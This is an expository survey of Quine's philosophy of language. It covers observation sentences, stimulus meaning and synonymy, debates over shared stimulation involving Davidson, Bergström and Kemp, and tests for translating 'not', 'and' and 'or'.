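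Agreement is a poor test of whether standing sentences in general are observational. "2 + 2 = 4" has the same empty stimulus meaning for everyone, but it doesn't report an observation. Quine therefore extends the notion of an observation sentence only to standing sentences that are close to being occasion sentences, such as "The tide is out". People can repeat their verdict on this sentence for some hours without looking again, but they agree when they do look, so a linguist could hope to translate it by roughly matching stimulus meanings. This method would fail for "There is a famous novelist on board", because passengers who see the same man at the rail will answer differently depending on what they have read. Quine is willing to call a sentence an observation sentence if it is observational enough. Only "Red" qualifies on a strict standard, while "Rabbit" and "The tide is out" also qualify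 on a more generous one.

The ranking also depends on the modulus. With a modulus of a few seconds, two people who get the same poor glimpse may disagree about "Gavagai?" because one of them saw rabbits earlier. With a modulus of half an hour, the earlier rabbits are part of that person's present stimulation, so the two have received different stimulations, and either would have said yes after the one that includes the rabbits. If the modulus included the years in which people get to know their friends, even "Bachelor" would become more observational. The notion is still usable, but we can say how observational a sentence is only after choosing a modulus.

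### Why "Bachelor" matches "Unmarried man" but not itself

Ana and Ben are two invented speakers of ordinary English. Tom is Ana's unmarried brother, whom Ben has never met. Luis married last month, which Ana has heard but Ben has not. Omar is a married colleague of Ben's whom Ana does not know.

| Face in view | Ana: "Bachelor?" | Ana: "Unmarried man?" | Ben: "Bachelor?" | Ben: "Unmarried man?" |
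|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | yes | yes | no verdict | no verdict |
| Luis | no | no | yes | yes |
| Omar | no verdict | no verdict | no | no |

Ana and Ben differ over "Bachelor" in every row, though both understand it. A linguist looking for a sentence with the same stimulus meaning for Ben as "Bachelor" has for Ana would find none, not even "Bachelor" itself. Quine explains this by the way people learn such words. They learn "red" and "rabbit" mostly by having examples pointed out, so their verdicts match what is in view. They learn "bachelor" through its connections with other sentences. These connections are much the same for everyone, but what a person says on seeing a face also depends on a nearly random personal history of gossip and introductions.

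The linguist also cannot learn from samples to predict a speaker's answers to "Bachelor?", because the faces that prompt a yes have no visible feature in common. With "Gavagai", the linguist notices after a few trials that every scene that prompted a yes had a rabbit in it, and predicts the next answer correctly. In principle, some very long sentence listing one face after another might have the same stimulus meaning for Ben as "Bachelor" has for Ana, but nobody would ever find it.

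For each speaker, however, the two columns are identical. Whatever prompts Ana to say yes or no to "Bachelor" prompts the same answer to "Unmarried man", so the two are stimulus-synonymous for her, and likewise for Ben. We can also call them synonymous for the whole community, meaning that they match for each member separately. But Quine holds that the stimulus meaning of "Bachelor" is nothing like its meaning in any ordinary sense, so two sentences can be stimulus-synonymous without sharing a "meaning".

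Comparing sentences for a single speaker also avoids several problems that arise when comparing them across two speakers. A flash that stuns Ana affects her responses to both sentences alike. If a bystander tells her that a man is single, she understands the remark whichever sentence she is asked about next. Quine's method even works for "Yes", "Uh huh" and "Quite", to which a speaker responds entirely on the basis of other people's words. He points out that a Martian could discover that "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" match for Ana without learning when to apply either. The Martian would ask her both questions after many kinds of stimulation, looking for one that got different answers. But it is hard to see why the Martian would think of comparing those two sentences.

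### Two sides of a nickel

This test works less well than its success with "Bachelor" suggests. Quine's example is an American five-cent coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. "Indian nickel" and "Buffalo nickel", used as occasion sentences, have different stimulus meanings for a boy who has only just seen such coins lying on a table. Once he turns them over, the stimulus meanings begin to merge.

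Whether "Indian nickel" and "Buffalo nickel" come to have exactly the same stimulus meaning for a speaker depends on how he would react to a coin he will probably never see. A novice who examined a specially made coin with the usual Indian's head but a different design on the back might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, and would then say yes to "Indian nickel?" and no to "Buffalo nickel?". An expert would conclude that the coin was a fake and say no to both. (Quine asks us to read the sentences as "Real Indian nickel" and "Real buffalo nickel", since even an expert may loosely call a fake nickel a nickel.) The two sentences are therefore stimulus-synonymous for the expert but not for the novice, though both believe equally sincerely that all Indian nickels are buffalo nickels.

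The expert knows more about coins than the novice and need not understand the words any differently. So two sentences can match within one speaker just because that speaker holds a factual belief too firmly for any stimulation within the modulus to shake. Quine gives another example from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, in which an explorer calls one peak "Everest" when he sees it from Tibet and another "Gaurisanker" when he sees it from Nepal. He then discovers that they are the same mountain. From then on the two sentences match for him, but what he has learned is geography. (Everest and Gauri Sankar are in fact separate mountains, which European geographers once confused. The example works as a story anyway.)

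Quine's partial remedy is to require that the two sentences match for nearly every speaker. The nickel sentences then fail because many speakers are novices, while "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" pass. This removes the effect of one person's expertise but not the effect of knowledge the whole community shares, as with the rabbit-fly.

The remedy gives the result most people would expect, but Quine doubts that it explains why they expect it. Nobody comes to feel that "bachelor" means "unmarried man" by estimating how other people would react to unfamiliar coins and men. He thinks the feeling comes from how we learned the words. We connect "nickel" directly with samples, but we have no shared samples for "bachelor". Without its link to "unmarried man", very little would keep different people's use of it consistent. Quine later based a modest notion of analyticity, or truth by meaning, on a similar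 idea. In this sense, a sentence is analytic for a speaker who learned that it was true by learning to use one or more of its words. He did not think that such sentences were therefore especially protected from revision.

### What a bilingual can add

If sentences like "Bachelor" match only within a single speaker, the obvious way to translate them is to use a speaker who knows both languages. The same faces will prompt someone fluent in English and Spanish to say yes to "Bachelor?" and to "¿Soltero?", so the two are stimulus-synonymous for that person. Quine would treat the bilingual as a sample of both communities. We can check how representative the bilingual is by seeing how smoothly he or she communicates in each community and by comparing other bilinguals.

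In radical translation there are no bilinguals to ask, but the linguist can become one by learning the language as a child would. The linguist can then compare "Soltero" with "Bachelor" by considering how he or she would answer each. This takes years, and by then the linguist is no longer an outside observer, but it extends translation from observation sentences to occasion sentences generally.

It also allows the linguist to say for the first time that a speaker has made a mistake. While matching observation sentences, the linguist has only the speakers' own verdicts to go on, and can discount one only now and then, to keep the translations simple. A linguist who has learned "Soltero" can tell a speaker who still applies it to Luis, who married last month, that this is wrong, and so can "bicker with the native as a brother", as Quine puts it.

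A bilingual coin expert would find that the Spanish for "Indian nickel" matched the English "Buffalo nickel", and would be a bad guide to translating either. Comparing several bilinguals would expose the error, unless they all shared the belief behind it. The method also covers only whole occasion sentences. A bilingual's present stimulations hardly ever change the verdict on a sentence like "Neutrinos lack mass", so there is almost nothing to compare.

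### Three definitions of an observation sentence

The 1960 definition compares stimulus meanings and allows for degrees. In *Epistemology Naturalized*, which proposes that the study of evidence become part of psychology, Quine (1969) reached a different definition by correcting a series of drafts. In the first draft, a sentence is an observation sentence if our verdict on it depends only on present stimulation. This fails because nobody can give a verdict without having learned the language, which takes a great deal of stored information. He therefore let the verdict also depend on whatever goes into understanding the sentence. But this requires a line between understanding a sentence and knowing further facts, and Quine had long denied that there was one.

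Quine then noticed that if a simple sentence were true by meaning alone, all fluent speakers could be expected to accept it. General acceptance is not the same as truth by meaning: everyone agrees that there have been black dogs, but no one thinks this follows from the meanings of the words. Quine was still content to use general acceptance in place of the distinction he rejected. An observation sentence thus became one on which all speakers of the language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation, whatever their past experience.

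In the 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers that included Carnap, disagreed about what observation sentences report. Some said sense impressions, and others said ordinary things, as in "A red cube is standing on the table". Otto Neurath wanted them to report that a named person was seeing something, as in "Otto now sees a red cube on the table". Quine's definition gave him a reason to prefer sentences about ordinary things, because speakers are more likely to agree about a cube than about anyone's private impressions.

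The definition would be empty if we counted people as speakers of the language only when they gave the expected verdict. Quine counts them as speakers if they can converse fluently in general, which doesn't depend on any one sentence. He allows for exceptions, such as blind speakers, by requiring agreement from most speakers instead of all.

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1990) counted an occasion sentence as an observation sentence if everyone who knows the language and witnesses the occasion can agree on it at once. Each speaker must associate the sentence with one range of stimulations that prompt a yes and another that prompt a no, and must be able to answer without investigating further. All competent witnesses must also give the same answer, which excludes reports of feelings. "It's raining", "It's getting cold" and "That's a rabbit" qualify.

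The main change from 1969 is that speakers now have to witness the same occasion instead of receiving the same stimulation. Two people on opposite sides of a rabbit receive different patterns of light, but they witness the same occasion and agree about it. Quine also no longer has to say when two people with different sensory receptors receive the same stimulation.

All three definitions rely on agreement, but not all of them allow for degrees. The 1969 and 1990 definitions make a sentence either an observation sentence or not one. In 1990 Quine admitted that this was a simplification, because a person who has always called white birds swans may not know what to say on first seeing a black one. Kemp traces Quine's changes of mind from a graded notion in 1960 to an absolute one in the 1992 edition of *Pursuit of Truth* and back to a graded one in 1993. In 1996 Quine returned to the absolute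 notion but added a separate scale for how theoretical a sentence is.

The graded notion handles fakes better than the later definitions do. Suppose two competent speakers have the same view of the papier-mâché rabbit, but only one of them watched a friend put it there. That speaker says no to "Rabbit?" and the other says yes. If we apply the later definitions strictly, this one case disqualifies "Rabbit", and similar cases would disqualify nearly every sentence about ordinary objects. On the 1960 account, "Rabbit" only becomes slightly less observational. Someone who prefers the later definitions has to restrict them to normal cases, which brings back the differences of degree they were meant to exclude.

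### Whether theory shapes all observation

By the 1960s many philosophers of science had come to doubt that observation could be neutral. Norwood Russell Hanson argued that what people observe varies with what they know. In an example that Quine takes up, an experienced physicist looks at some apparatus and sees an X-ray tube, while a beginner sees a glass and metal instrument with wires and screws. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), described cases in which a change of theory seemed to change what scientists saw. Followers of Aristotle saw a stone on a string falling with difficulty, whereas Galileo saw a pendulum. If rival theorists see different things, it is unclear what evidence could decide between their theories. Bechtel and Stiffler (1978) note in *Observationality* that many people thought such arguments seriously undermined the objectivity of science.

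Quine's first answer, in 1969, was that what counts as an observation sentence depends on the community. Physicists who work with X-rays will all say yes to "That's an X-ray tube" at a glance, so it is an observation sentence among them. It isn't one among English speakers at large, but we can always find a sentence that nearly all of them would agree on, such as one about glass and wires.

Paul Churchland pressed the objection further in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979). He argued that the terms in our observation reports get their meaning from the theories in which we use them, so even the plainest description depends on theory. He also argued that we could learn to make our reports in the terms of a better theory. For example, we could learn to report the average kinetic energy of the molecules in the air instead of reporting that the air is warm.

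Jerry Fodor replied to arguments of this kind in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984). He relied on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who know from measuring the lines that they are equal still see one as longer. Fodor concluded that perception is largely unaffected by what we believe, so people with the same senses will see much the same things however much their theories differ. Churchland answered in 1988 that training can change perception even where belief alone cannot. For instance, people who wear lenses that make everything look upside down gradually adapt to them.

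Quine does not need to take sides in this dispute, because he defines observation sentences by people's verdicts and not by how things look to them. Fodor's example therefore helps him less than one might expect. The illusion may look the same to a person who knows it and to a newcomer, but when asked whether the upper line is longer, the first says no and the second says yes. Churchland's example also damages Quine's view less than one might expect. If a whole community learned to say "High kinetic energy" on just those occasions when we say "It's warm", the sentence would be an observation sentence for them, and a radical translator who went by stimulus meaning would translate it as "It's warm".

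This is close to Quine's own reply. In 1990 Quine argued that every observation sentence, from the simplest to the most technical, is theory-free when taken as a whole but theory-laden when taken word by word. As a whole, the sentence is linked to a range of stimulations, and its words matter no more than its syllables. A child can learn to say "Water" at the right times without knowing any chemistry. But the word "water" also occurs in sentences about H₂O, so when the child grows up and takes the old sentence word by word, it is connected with a great deal of theory. It would be a mistake to conclude that the child was relying on chemistry all along. Quine calls this mistake the fallacy of conceptual retrojection, a name he takes from the philosopher Roderick Firth.

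The reply also applies to technical sentences. "Hydrogen sulfide is escaping" contains two technical words, and a chemist learns the sentence by putting words together rather than by direct conditioning. But once a group of chemists all assent to it as soon as they smell the gas, the sentence as a whole is linked to a range of stimulations, however they learned it.

On this view, theory-ladenness is also useful because it links observation sentences to theory. Some earlier philosophers, including Hans Reichenbach, divided words into observational and theoretical ones, and then needed special "bridge principles" to connect observation sentences with theoretical sentences. Quine starts from whole sentences, so he can let the same word occur in both kinds. If "water" never appeared in theoretical sentences, reports about water could not count for or against a chemical theory. Starting from whole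 sentences also lets him avoid deciding in advance what objects, if any, the words refer to.

On this reply, people with rival theories can still agree about whether a prediction came true. Kuhn's Aristotelian and Galileo can both say yes to "It's swinging". They will explain the swinging differently, and may disagree about which theory it counts against, but neither needs the other's theory to see it. The reply does not support the older hope for a theory-free vocabulary, which Quine did not share.

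The argument also leaves open how often rival scientists agree in this way. It shows that they can agree on a sentence as a whole even if each of its words is theory-laden, but not that there are enough such sentences to decide any particular dispute. Bechtel and Stiffler thought that Quine's criterion met one version of the objection, and that only a study of real scientific cases could show whether it met the more serious one.

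Relativity to a community creates a further difficulty, because most of the sentences that scientists use as evidence are observational only for specialists. Kemp (2024), in *Quine, evidence, and our science*, gives two everyday examples, an angler's "I felt a nibble" and a musician's naming of a chord by ear. Quine holds that scientists who perversely kept demanding further evidence would mostly end up with sentences that any speaker could judge. He allows a few exceptions, such as the indescribable smell of some uncommon gas.

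After falling back in this way, scientists still need background knowledge to connect their observations to their predictions. Quine describes a team of mineralogists who predict that a pink mineral will give off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. They check by reading a thermometer and sniffing. If an outsider doubts them, they can retreat to "The mercury is level with the mark" and "It smells of rotten eggs", which anyone can confirm. But these sentences bear on the prediction only for someone who accepts that thermometers work and that hydrogen sulfide has that smell. The retreat moves some of the theory from the observation sentence into the argument that starts from it, where the outsider can still dispute it. This helps by bringing the disputed claim into the open, but the outsider does not have to accept as much as the mineralogists do.

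A community may also agree because everyone in it makes the same mistake. Suppose everyone in a village believes that a certain rash marks a witch, and says yes to "Witch" on seeing it. "Witch" is then an observation sentence there by any of Quine's three definitions, and remains one until a fluent speaker comes to doubt the belief. Quine must accept this result because he rejects a line between meaning and shared information. It causes little trouble for a translator, since "Person with that rash" would match the villagers' verdicts well enough. It is more awkward for Quine's claim that scientists can settle disputes by appealing to observation sentences, because the villagers would count every such rash as further evidence of witches. His best defense is to widen the community to include people who do not share the belief. Its members would then disagree about "Witch" but still agree about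 the rash.

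## What it means for two speakers to share a stimulation

A linguist who matches "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" assumes that the same stimulations prompt the speaker to assent to "Gavagai" and the linguist to assent to "Rabbit". If a visual stimulation is a pattern of light, two people can share it, because the same pattern can reach both people's eyes. But Kemp reports that in a 1965 lecture, "Propositional Objects", Quine explained that he had meant the firing of receptors all along, and no two people have any receptors in common.

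A stimulation of Ana is a set of her receptors that fire together, and the affirmative stimulus meaning of "Rabbit" for her is a class of such sets. For Ben, it is a class of sets of his receptors. Since no receptor belongs to both people, the two stimulus meanings can't be the same, however well Ana and Ben agree about rabbits. To compare them, we would need a map that pairs each of her receptors with one of his. We could then count his stimulation as the same as hers if the receptors firing in him were the ones paired with those firing in her.

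If everyone's receptors had the same layout, we could use anatomy to match one speaker's receptors to another's. *Between the Proximal and the Distal* (Vilardo 2022) quotes a passage in which Quine calls this assumption absurd. He thought full likeness of receptors was implausible, and that in any case it "surely ought not to matter". The second point is more fundamental. If a surgeon found that Ben's retinas had an unusual layout, nobody would conclude that he had always meant something odd by "It's raining". Quine had already compared speakers of one language to bushes trimmed into the shape of identical elephants, although the twigs inside differ from bush to bush.

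Quine's 1965 lecture also asked, in a passage that appears in *Princípios, seu papel na filosofia e nas ciências*, whether we would have to despair of relating our language to that of Martians just because our nerve endings did not match theirs. He clearly expected the answer no. Kemp (2017), in *Quine, publicity, and pre-established harmony*, adds the case of porpoises, whose squeaks we ought to be able to translate if they amount to a language.

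### One speaker at a time

Quine's first response was to avoid the comparison. In "Empirical Content" (1981) he defined an observation sentence for a single speaker. If the speaker answers yes to the sentence on one occasion, she must answer yes on any other occasion when exactly the same receptors fire, and likewise for no. "Bachelor" fails this test for Ana, because she answers yes when she sees her brother Tom this month but would answer no after his wedding, even if the same receptors fired. Quine then counted a sentence as observational for a community if it was observational for each member. He thought this was enough for studying scientific method, and left likeness between speakers to the theory of translation.

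At a conference in St. Louis in 1988, the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström pointed out that it is not enough, even for scientific method, that each member of a community answers consistently, because different members can still answer differently. Suppose that Ruth, who grew up in Yorkshire, and Carl, who grew up in Ohio, both learned "Robin" by having birds pointed out to them. The British robin is a small bird with an orange breast, while the American robin is a much larger thrush, so Ruth and Carl may give different answers when they see the same bird.

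| In view | Ruth: "Robin?" | Carl: "Robin?" |
|---|---|---|
| European robin | yes | no |
| American robin | no | yes |
| Sparrow | no | no |

Ruth always gives the same answer to "Robin?" when the same receptors of hers fire, and Carl does the same with his. By the 1981 definition, "Robin" is therefore an observation sentence for a community of the two, even though they disagree about every robin they see. If a theory predicted a robin at the feeder by noon, one of them would count the bird as evidence for the theory and the other would count it as evidence against, which is the kind of dispute observation sentences were supposed to settle.

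Quine accepted the objection and found it odd that he had missed the problem, since he had come close to it in a 1974 lecture. He said there that an angler's "I just felt a nibble" is observational for every individual but not for the group. Each angler answers reliably about his own line, but a friend beside him feels nothing.

### Giving up likeness

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine kept the 1981 condition for each speaker and added that all speakers must give the same verdict when they witness the occasion. "Robin" and "I just felt a nibble" meet the 1981 condition but not the added one. We decide whether someone counts as witnessing an occasion by imagining ourselves in that person's position.

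Quine came to hold that "we can simply do without" likeness of stimulation between speakers. The linguist hears "Gavagai" where he might have said "Rabbit" had he been in the speaker's position. He then tries "Gavagai" himself on other occasions that would have prompted him to say "Rabbit", and watches for approval. Quine called this skill empathy. A parent uses it to judge whether a child's "Red" was apt, by noticing which way the child is facing and how things would look from there. People do this well without knowing any optics, much as they recognise faces they couldn't draw.

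Giving up shared stimulus meaning weakened Quine's earlier claim that there is a fact about whether "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. He admitted that it also blurred the special factual standing of observation sentences. How fluently people converse and how effectively they negotiate using a given translation manual remained wholly factual matters, but they make manuals better or worse rather than right or wrong. Comparisons within one speaker were unaffected. "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" still match for Ana, because both stimulus meanings involve only her own receptors.

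In *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism* (2001), Bergström tried to define a firmer standard than fluency. On his proposal, one speaker's sentence has the same empirical meaning as another's if the sentences' stimulus meanings lead the two speakers to assent and dissent on the same occasions. Ana's receptors determine her answers and Ben's determine his, but we compare only the answers. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" would then match in empirical meaning without any map between the speakers' receptors.

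The proposal depends on what an occasion is. Kemp takes Quine's occasions to be suitably sized regions of space and time, which at least makes them physical. But Ben can be in the same region as a rabbit and have his back to it. We would not count his "no" as disagreement with Ana, because he has not witnessed what she has. Quine's only rule for excluding him is that we should imagine what can be seen from where he is.

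### Why the answers agree

Empathy lets the linguist predict what the speaker will say, but it does not explain why the predictions are so often right. In "Progress on Two Fronts" (1996), Quine asked why the speaker's and the linguist's standards of similarity match if their receptors differ. In his example, a rabbit appears and the speaker says "Gavagai". Later another rabbit appears, the linguist says "Gavagai", and the speaker agrees. The two occasions are alike for each of them by that person's own standards.

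Quine thought we could test one person's standards without comparing them with anyone else's. Vilardo quotes the procedure from his *From Stimulus to Science* (1995):

1. The subject happens to make some movement during one stimulation, and we reward it.
2. We present a second, somewhat similar stimulation. The subject makes the movement again, and this time we penalise it.
3. We present a third stimulation, intermediate between the other two. If the subject makes the movement despite the recent penalty, the third stimulation is more similar for that subject to the first than to the second.

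Suppose an outside event *e* produces the stimulation *a*(*e*) in Ana and *b*(*e*) in Ben. Their standards of similarity are in harmony over three events if *a*(*e*₁) is more similar to *a*(*e*₂) than to *a*(*e*₃) for Ana exactly when *b*(*e*₁) is more similar to *b*(*e*₂) than to *b*(*e*₃) for Ben. The events might be two rabbits and a tree coming into view. We never compare a stimulation of Ana's with one of Ben's, so it doesn't matter how their receptors differ.

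Quine explained the harmony between people's standards of similarity by natural selection. Animals expect similar stimulations to have similar sequels, and those whose expectations came true were better at catching prey and avoiding predators. Selection therefore favoured inborn standards of similarity that fitted the environment, and people share these standards because they share ancestors. He called this a preestablished harmony, a phrase he took from Leibniz, who had credited God with coordinating things that do not interact. In *Preestablished Harmony*, a reply to the philosopher Gary Ebbs written in 1995, Quine (2016) described the point as vital to his developing views and blamed his own exposition for readers' missing it. According to a note that Hubálek (2025) quotes, selection "dissolves disparateness of neural input into a like output".

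The evolutionary account explains why empathy works, but harmony between two speakers' standards doesn't by itself make them agree. Ruth and Carl may well sort birds the same way, with European robins in one group and American robins in another. They disagree over "Robin" because their teachers attached the word to different groups. Quine therefore still needs to require that speakers agree on the occasion, and Kemp reads the evolutionary account as defending the definition in *Pursuit of Truth*, not replacing it. The account also helps less with Martians than with other people, because Martians share no ancestors with us. Any harmony between their standards and ours would have to come from similar pressures in a different environment.

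### Davidson's external cause

Donald Davidson had proposed a more direct solution at a Stanford meeting in 1986. He moved the stimulus from the surface of the body to the nearest common cause of the two speakers' responses. When the linguist says "Rabbit" and the speaker says "Gavagai", that cause is the rabbit. Davidson called his account "distal" and Quine's "proximal". On the distal account, two speakers' sentences have the same meaning when the same objects, events or situations cause, or would cause, both speakers to assent and dissent.

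Davidson argued that the proximal account leads to scepticism. Suppose a woman's nerves are arranged so that squirrels produce in her the pattern of stimulation that rabbits produce in us, and she says "Gavagai" whenever she sees a squirrel. If the pattern determines meaning, we should translate her sentence as "Rabbit" and conclude that she is wrong every time, though a sensible linguist would surely translate it as "Squirrel". As Greimann (2005) summarises the objection, a linguist could interpret a speaker correctly and still attribute massive error to her. Davidson added that a person who noticed how badly wrong everyone else was would have reason to wonder about her own beliefs.

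Bergström replies that the example assumes that two people can have the same pattern of stimulation, which is impossible because their receptors differ. Davidson had considered a version of the proximal account that avoids this assumption by treating different patterns in different people as equivalent. That version needs a way to match Ana's patterns with Ben's. Davidson thought that only the shared outside cause, here the rabbit, could provide one, and he called the result "a distal theory in transparent disguise".

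Bergström denies that his proposal is distal, because it compares verdicts on occasions and mentions no causes. That is a fair point, but an occasion is outside both speakers, so his proposal isn't purely proximal either. Quine said in 1990 that he had moved to a position between his old view and Davidson's.

Quine still declined to treat the rabbit as the stimulus, and gave two reasons. He wanted to explain how people get from the firing of their receptors to talk about rabbits and, eventually, to science. An account that starts with rabbits as the things speakers respond to takes part of this achievement for granted. He also pointed out that some observation sentences, such as "It's dark", have no object to serve as the shared cause. Davidson could say that the cause is a situation, but Quine found situations vague and thought them too much like facts and propositions, which he rejected.

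Neither reason is decisive. Someone can study how people come to refer to rabbits and still use rabbits to explain translation, as Kemp notes in his 2017 paper. A doctor can likewise use a thermometer without first explaining how mercury expands. And if Quine may speak of occasions as regions of space and time, Davidson may say that the cause of "It's dark" is the lack of light in such a region. Vilardo also cites the philosopher Robert Sinclair's complaint that Quine never directly answered Davidson's main question of what gives our utterances their content. Sinclair and Vilardo attribute this to a difference in aims, since Quine was interested in evidence and doubted there could be an objective science of meaning.

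The distal account also faces difficulties. Bergström points out that yesterday's rain and today's are different events, so if a sentence keeps its meaning only when the identical event causes assent, "It's raining" changes its meaning with each shower. Davidson could require only the same kind of event, but then he has to say which events are of the same kind. If they are the ones that speakers respond to alike, sameness of meaning depends on the speakers' dispositions.

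Mistakes also cause trouble for the distal account. Suppose Bergström looks out of the window, sees water from a lawn sprinkler and says "It's raining". The sprinkler caused his assent, but he has not said anything about sprinklers. Davidson can reply that the meaning depends on what *usually* causes assent. This handles occasional mistakes but not a lasting change in what causes assent. In an example that Bergström owes to Folke Tersman, a man learns "That's red" in the ordinary way, and then something, perhaps a pair of spectacles, makes green things fire the receptors that red things used to fire. On the distal account, his sentence now means "That's green", whereas on the proximal account it still means "That's red" and he is wrong when he says it of green things.

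Bergström finds the second verdict at least as plausible, though he doubts that there is any fact of the matter. Its appeal depends on our knowing how the man used to talk. A linguist who met him only after the change, and knew nothing about the spectacles, would translate his sentence as "That's green" and would have no trouble talking with him about lawns.

Greimann thinks that Davidson's argument from scepticism fails but that the proximal theory is untenable anyway. In *Davidson's Criticism of the proximal theory of meaning*, he argues that the theory makes the truth of "Snow is white" depend entirely on the speaker and not on snow. This would be a serious objection if Quine had meant stimulations to determine which sentences are true. But Quine told Davidson that empiricism is a theory of evidence, of what warrants belief, and joined him in rejecting it as a theory of truth.

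### Kemp's stimulus field

Kemp's own solution, in his 2022 paper, is to go back to the pattern of light. He proposes replacing Quine's stimulus meaning with a "stimulus field", which records what reaches the body instead of which receptors respond. The field covers a layer about a centimetre thick around a person's body, like a close-fitting suit, and includes whatever light, sound, heat and airborne chemicals in that layer make a difference to the person's verdicts. The same light or gas can reach two people even though they don't share receptors.

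Each piece of data has four parts, ⟨O, L, *f*, *v*⟩, where O is the sentence that the linguist asks, L is a place on the body, *f* is the physical influence there, and *v* is the verdict. Two of Kemp's examples are:

- ⟨"Rotten eggs?", nose, hydrogen sulphide, yes⟩
- ⟨"Warm?", left cheek, 32°C, yes⟩

For sight, he imagines a pinhole camera between the eyes, facing the same way they do and recording a short film. The linguist collects such data for many people and keeps the entries that hold for a large majority, say 95 per cent. These entries make up the sentence's stimulus field for the community. Bodies differ in size, but the linguist can match left cheek with left cheek and discard the few cases in which size affects the verdict.

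"It's dark" suits this method well. The camera records almost no light, nearly everyone says yes, and nobody has to find an object or situation for the sentence to be about. But it still has the problem that "Bright" had with the dim lamp. In the same dim room, someone who has just come in from sunshine may say yes to "Dark?" while someone who has been sitting there says no. Kemp can use a film long enough to include the sunshine, or drop the case because too few people agree about it.

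"That's a rabbit" is a harder case. Suppose Ana sees the rabbit from the side while Ben sees it from the front. The cameras record different films, so the two have not received the same light, yet both say yes. They share a disposition, since each would also have said yes to the other's film. Both films therefore belong to the affirmative part of the field for each speaker. This is enough for the sentences to match, even if the speakers' receptors differ or the rabbit is a convincing papier-mâché model.

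But nothing in the two films shows why they belong together. They have little in common as patterns of light, and it is people who find them alike. Kemp suggests that a translator could put on virtual-reality goggles, watch the films that get a yes to "Gavagai?", and notice that a rabbit appears in all of them. The translator would notice this only by having similarity standards like the speaker's. Kemp does not need Quine's harmony to say what two speakers share, but his translator relies on it to recognise what the films have in common. (Kemp accepts that the harmony is real, and treats it as a matter for the biology of perception.)

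The simple camera also records the whole view without recording where in it the eyes are pointing, so a person who looks straight at a distant rabbit and one who overlooks it may have the same film but give different answers. Kemp expects repeated trials to show that such cases are noise. For touch, his data sometimes include an outside object, the kind of cause he wanted to leave out. The entry for "Solid", for example, describes the subject seizing something like a baseball. Recording the pressure on the hand instead might avoid this, but it would make the entry much more complicated.

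The stimulus field does not solve the separate problem of background knowledge. A poor glimpse of an animal with the rabbit-fly beside it would get a yes to "Gavagai?" from more than 95 per cent of the local people, but not a yes to "Rabbit?" from English speakers, so the two fields would differ.

Kemp's method does better than Quine's in the case of the Martians. Suppose they sense only magnetic fields. A translator could learn nothing about one Martian from a list of the receptors that fire in another. With Kemp's method, the translator could find out which magnetic changes prompt nearly all of them to assent, and then look for what causes those changes. Kemp admits that this would be laborious and might fail.

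### What each account leaves determinate

Radical translation depends on whether speakers' dispositions can make "Rabbit" the right translation of "Gavagai". If sameness of stimulus meaning requires the same receptors, they can't, because the speaker and the linguist have different receptors and so no sentence of one has the same stimulus meaning as any sentence of the other. Only comparisons within one person, such as a bilingual, remain determinate. Bergström suggests that the linguist's hypothesis is really about such a comparison, and predicts that the two sentences would have the same stimulus meaning for the linguist after he had learned the language.

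Once we choose a threshold, such as 95 per cent, stimulus fields make the comparison between communities determinate again. Whether that share of people would say yes when a given pattern of light reached their eyes is a fact about their dispositions, even if no one runs the experiment. With a lower threshold, more of the poor glimpses would count, and two fields that matched before might no longer match.

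If translation only has to preserve agreement on occasions, dispositions also settle the clear cases. When both people have a good view of a rabbit, there is a fact about whether the speaker would say yes to "Gavagai?" There may be no such fact when one of them only partly sees what is happening, since Quine relies on our judgement of what the other person can see.

Davidson's account seems to promise the most because it would tell us what the speaker is talking about, not just when the speaker will agree. But whenever a rabbit causes a speaker to say yes, the side of the rabbit facing the speaker and the light coming from it are causes too. To choose among these causes, Davidson picks the one that is salient to both speaker and interpreter, and he explains salience by the responses that people share. His account therefore depends on much the same likeness between people that Quine explains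 by natural selection.

Quine doubted that this could determine an object. We could take "rabbit" to stand for the whole universe minus a rabbit, adjust the rest of the language to fit, and leave "There's a rabbit" associated with the same stimulations. According to Vilardo, Davidson regarded this relativity as harmless. Quine concluded that the linguist's evidence supports only a translation of the sentence as a whole, though he still expected rival manuals to agree more firmly on observation sentences than on anything else.

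## Which logical words can be translated from assent and dissent

In 1960 Quine left most of theory open to rival translations, but not all of logic. In *Translation and Meaning*, the chapter of *Word and Object* that introduces the rabbit example "Gavagai", he held that a linguist who can recognise assent and dissent can also recognise words for "not", "and" and "or". He thought assent and dissent could not identify "all", "some", "same" or the plural ending.

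### Tests for "not", "and" and "or"

Quine gave a test for each of three constructions:

- **Negation** turns any short sentence that a speaker would assent to into one that she would dissent from, and vice versa.
- **Conjunction** joins sentences into a compound that she would assent to when, and only when, she would assent to each part.
- **Alternation** joins sentences into a compound that she would dissent from when, and only when, she would dissent from each part.

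Suppose the linguist has translated "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" and "Yart" as "White", and notices that speakers often put the particle "ko" between two sentences. The linguist asks about both parts and the compound in five situations:

| In view | "Gavagai?" | "Yart?" | "Gavagai ko yart?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White rabbit | yes | yes | yes |
| Brown rabbit | yes | no | no |
| White flower | no | yes | no |
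| Brown dog | no | no | no |
| Brown rabbit beside a white flower | yes | yes | yes |

The speaker assents to the compound in exactly the rows where she assents to both parts, the first and the last, so "ko" passes the test for conjunction. It fails the test for alternation because, in front of a brown rabbit, she dissents from the compound but from only one of its parts.

The last row rules out another translation. If "Gavagai ko yart" meant "White rabbit", the speaker would give the same answers in the first four rows but say no in the fifth, where the rabbit is brown and only the flower is white. "White rabbit" is not a truth function of "Rabbit" and "White". A truth function combines sentences so that the truth or falsity of the parts always fixes that of the whole. Quine thought one could write a similar test for every truth function. For "neither … nor", the speaker would have to assent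 to the compound exactly when she dissented from both parts.

These tests depend on whether the speaker assents or dissents, not on the stimulations that prompt her, so the linguist can also apply them to standing sentences, with nothing in particular in view. Stimulus meaning could not distinguish "2 + 2 = 4" from "2 + 2 = 5". But if adding a particle changes a speaker's assent to the first into dissent, and her dissent from the second into assent, that is good evidence that the particle expresses negation.

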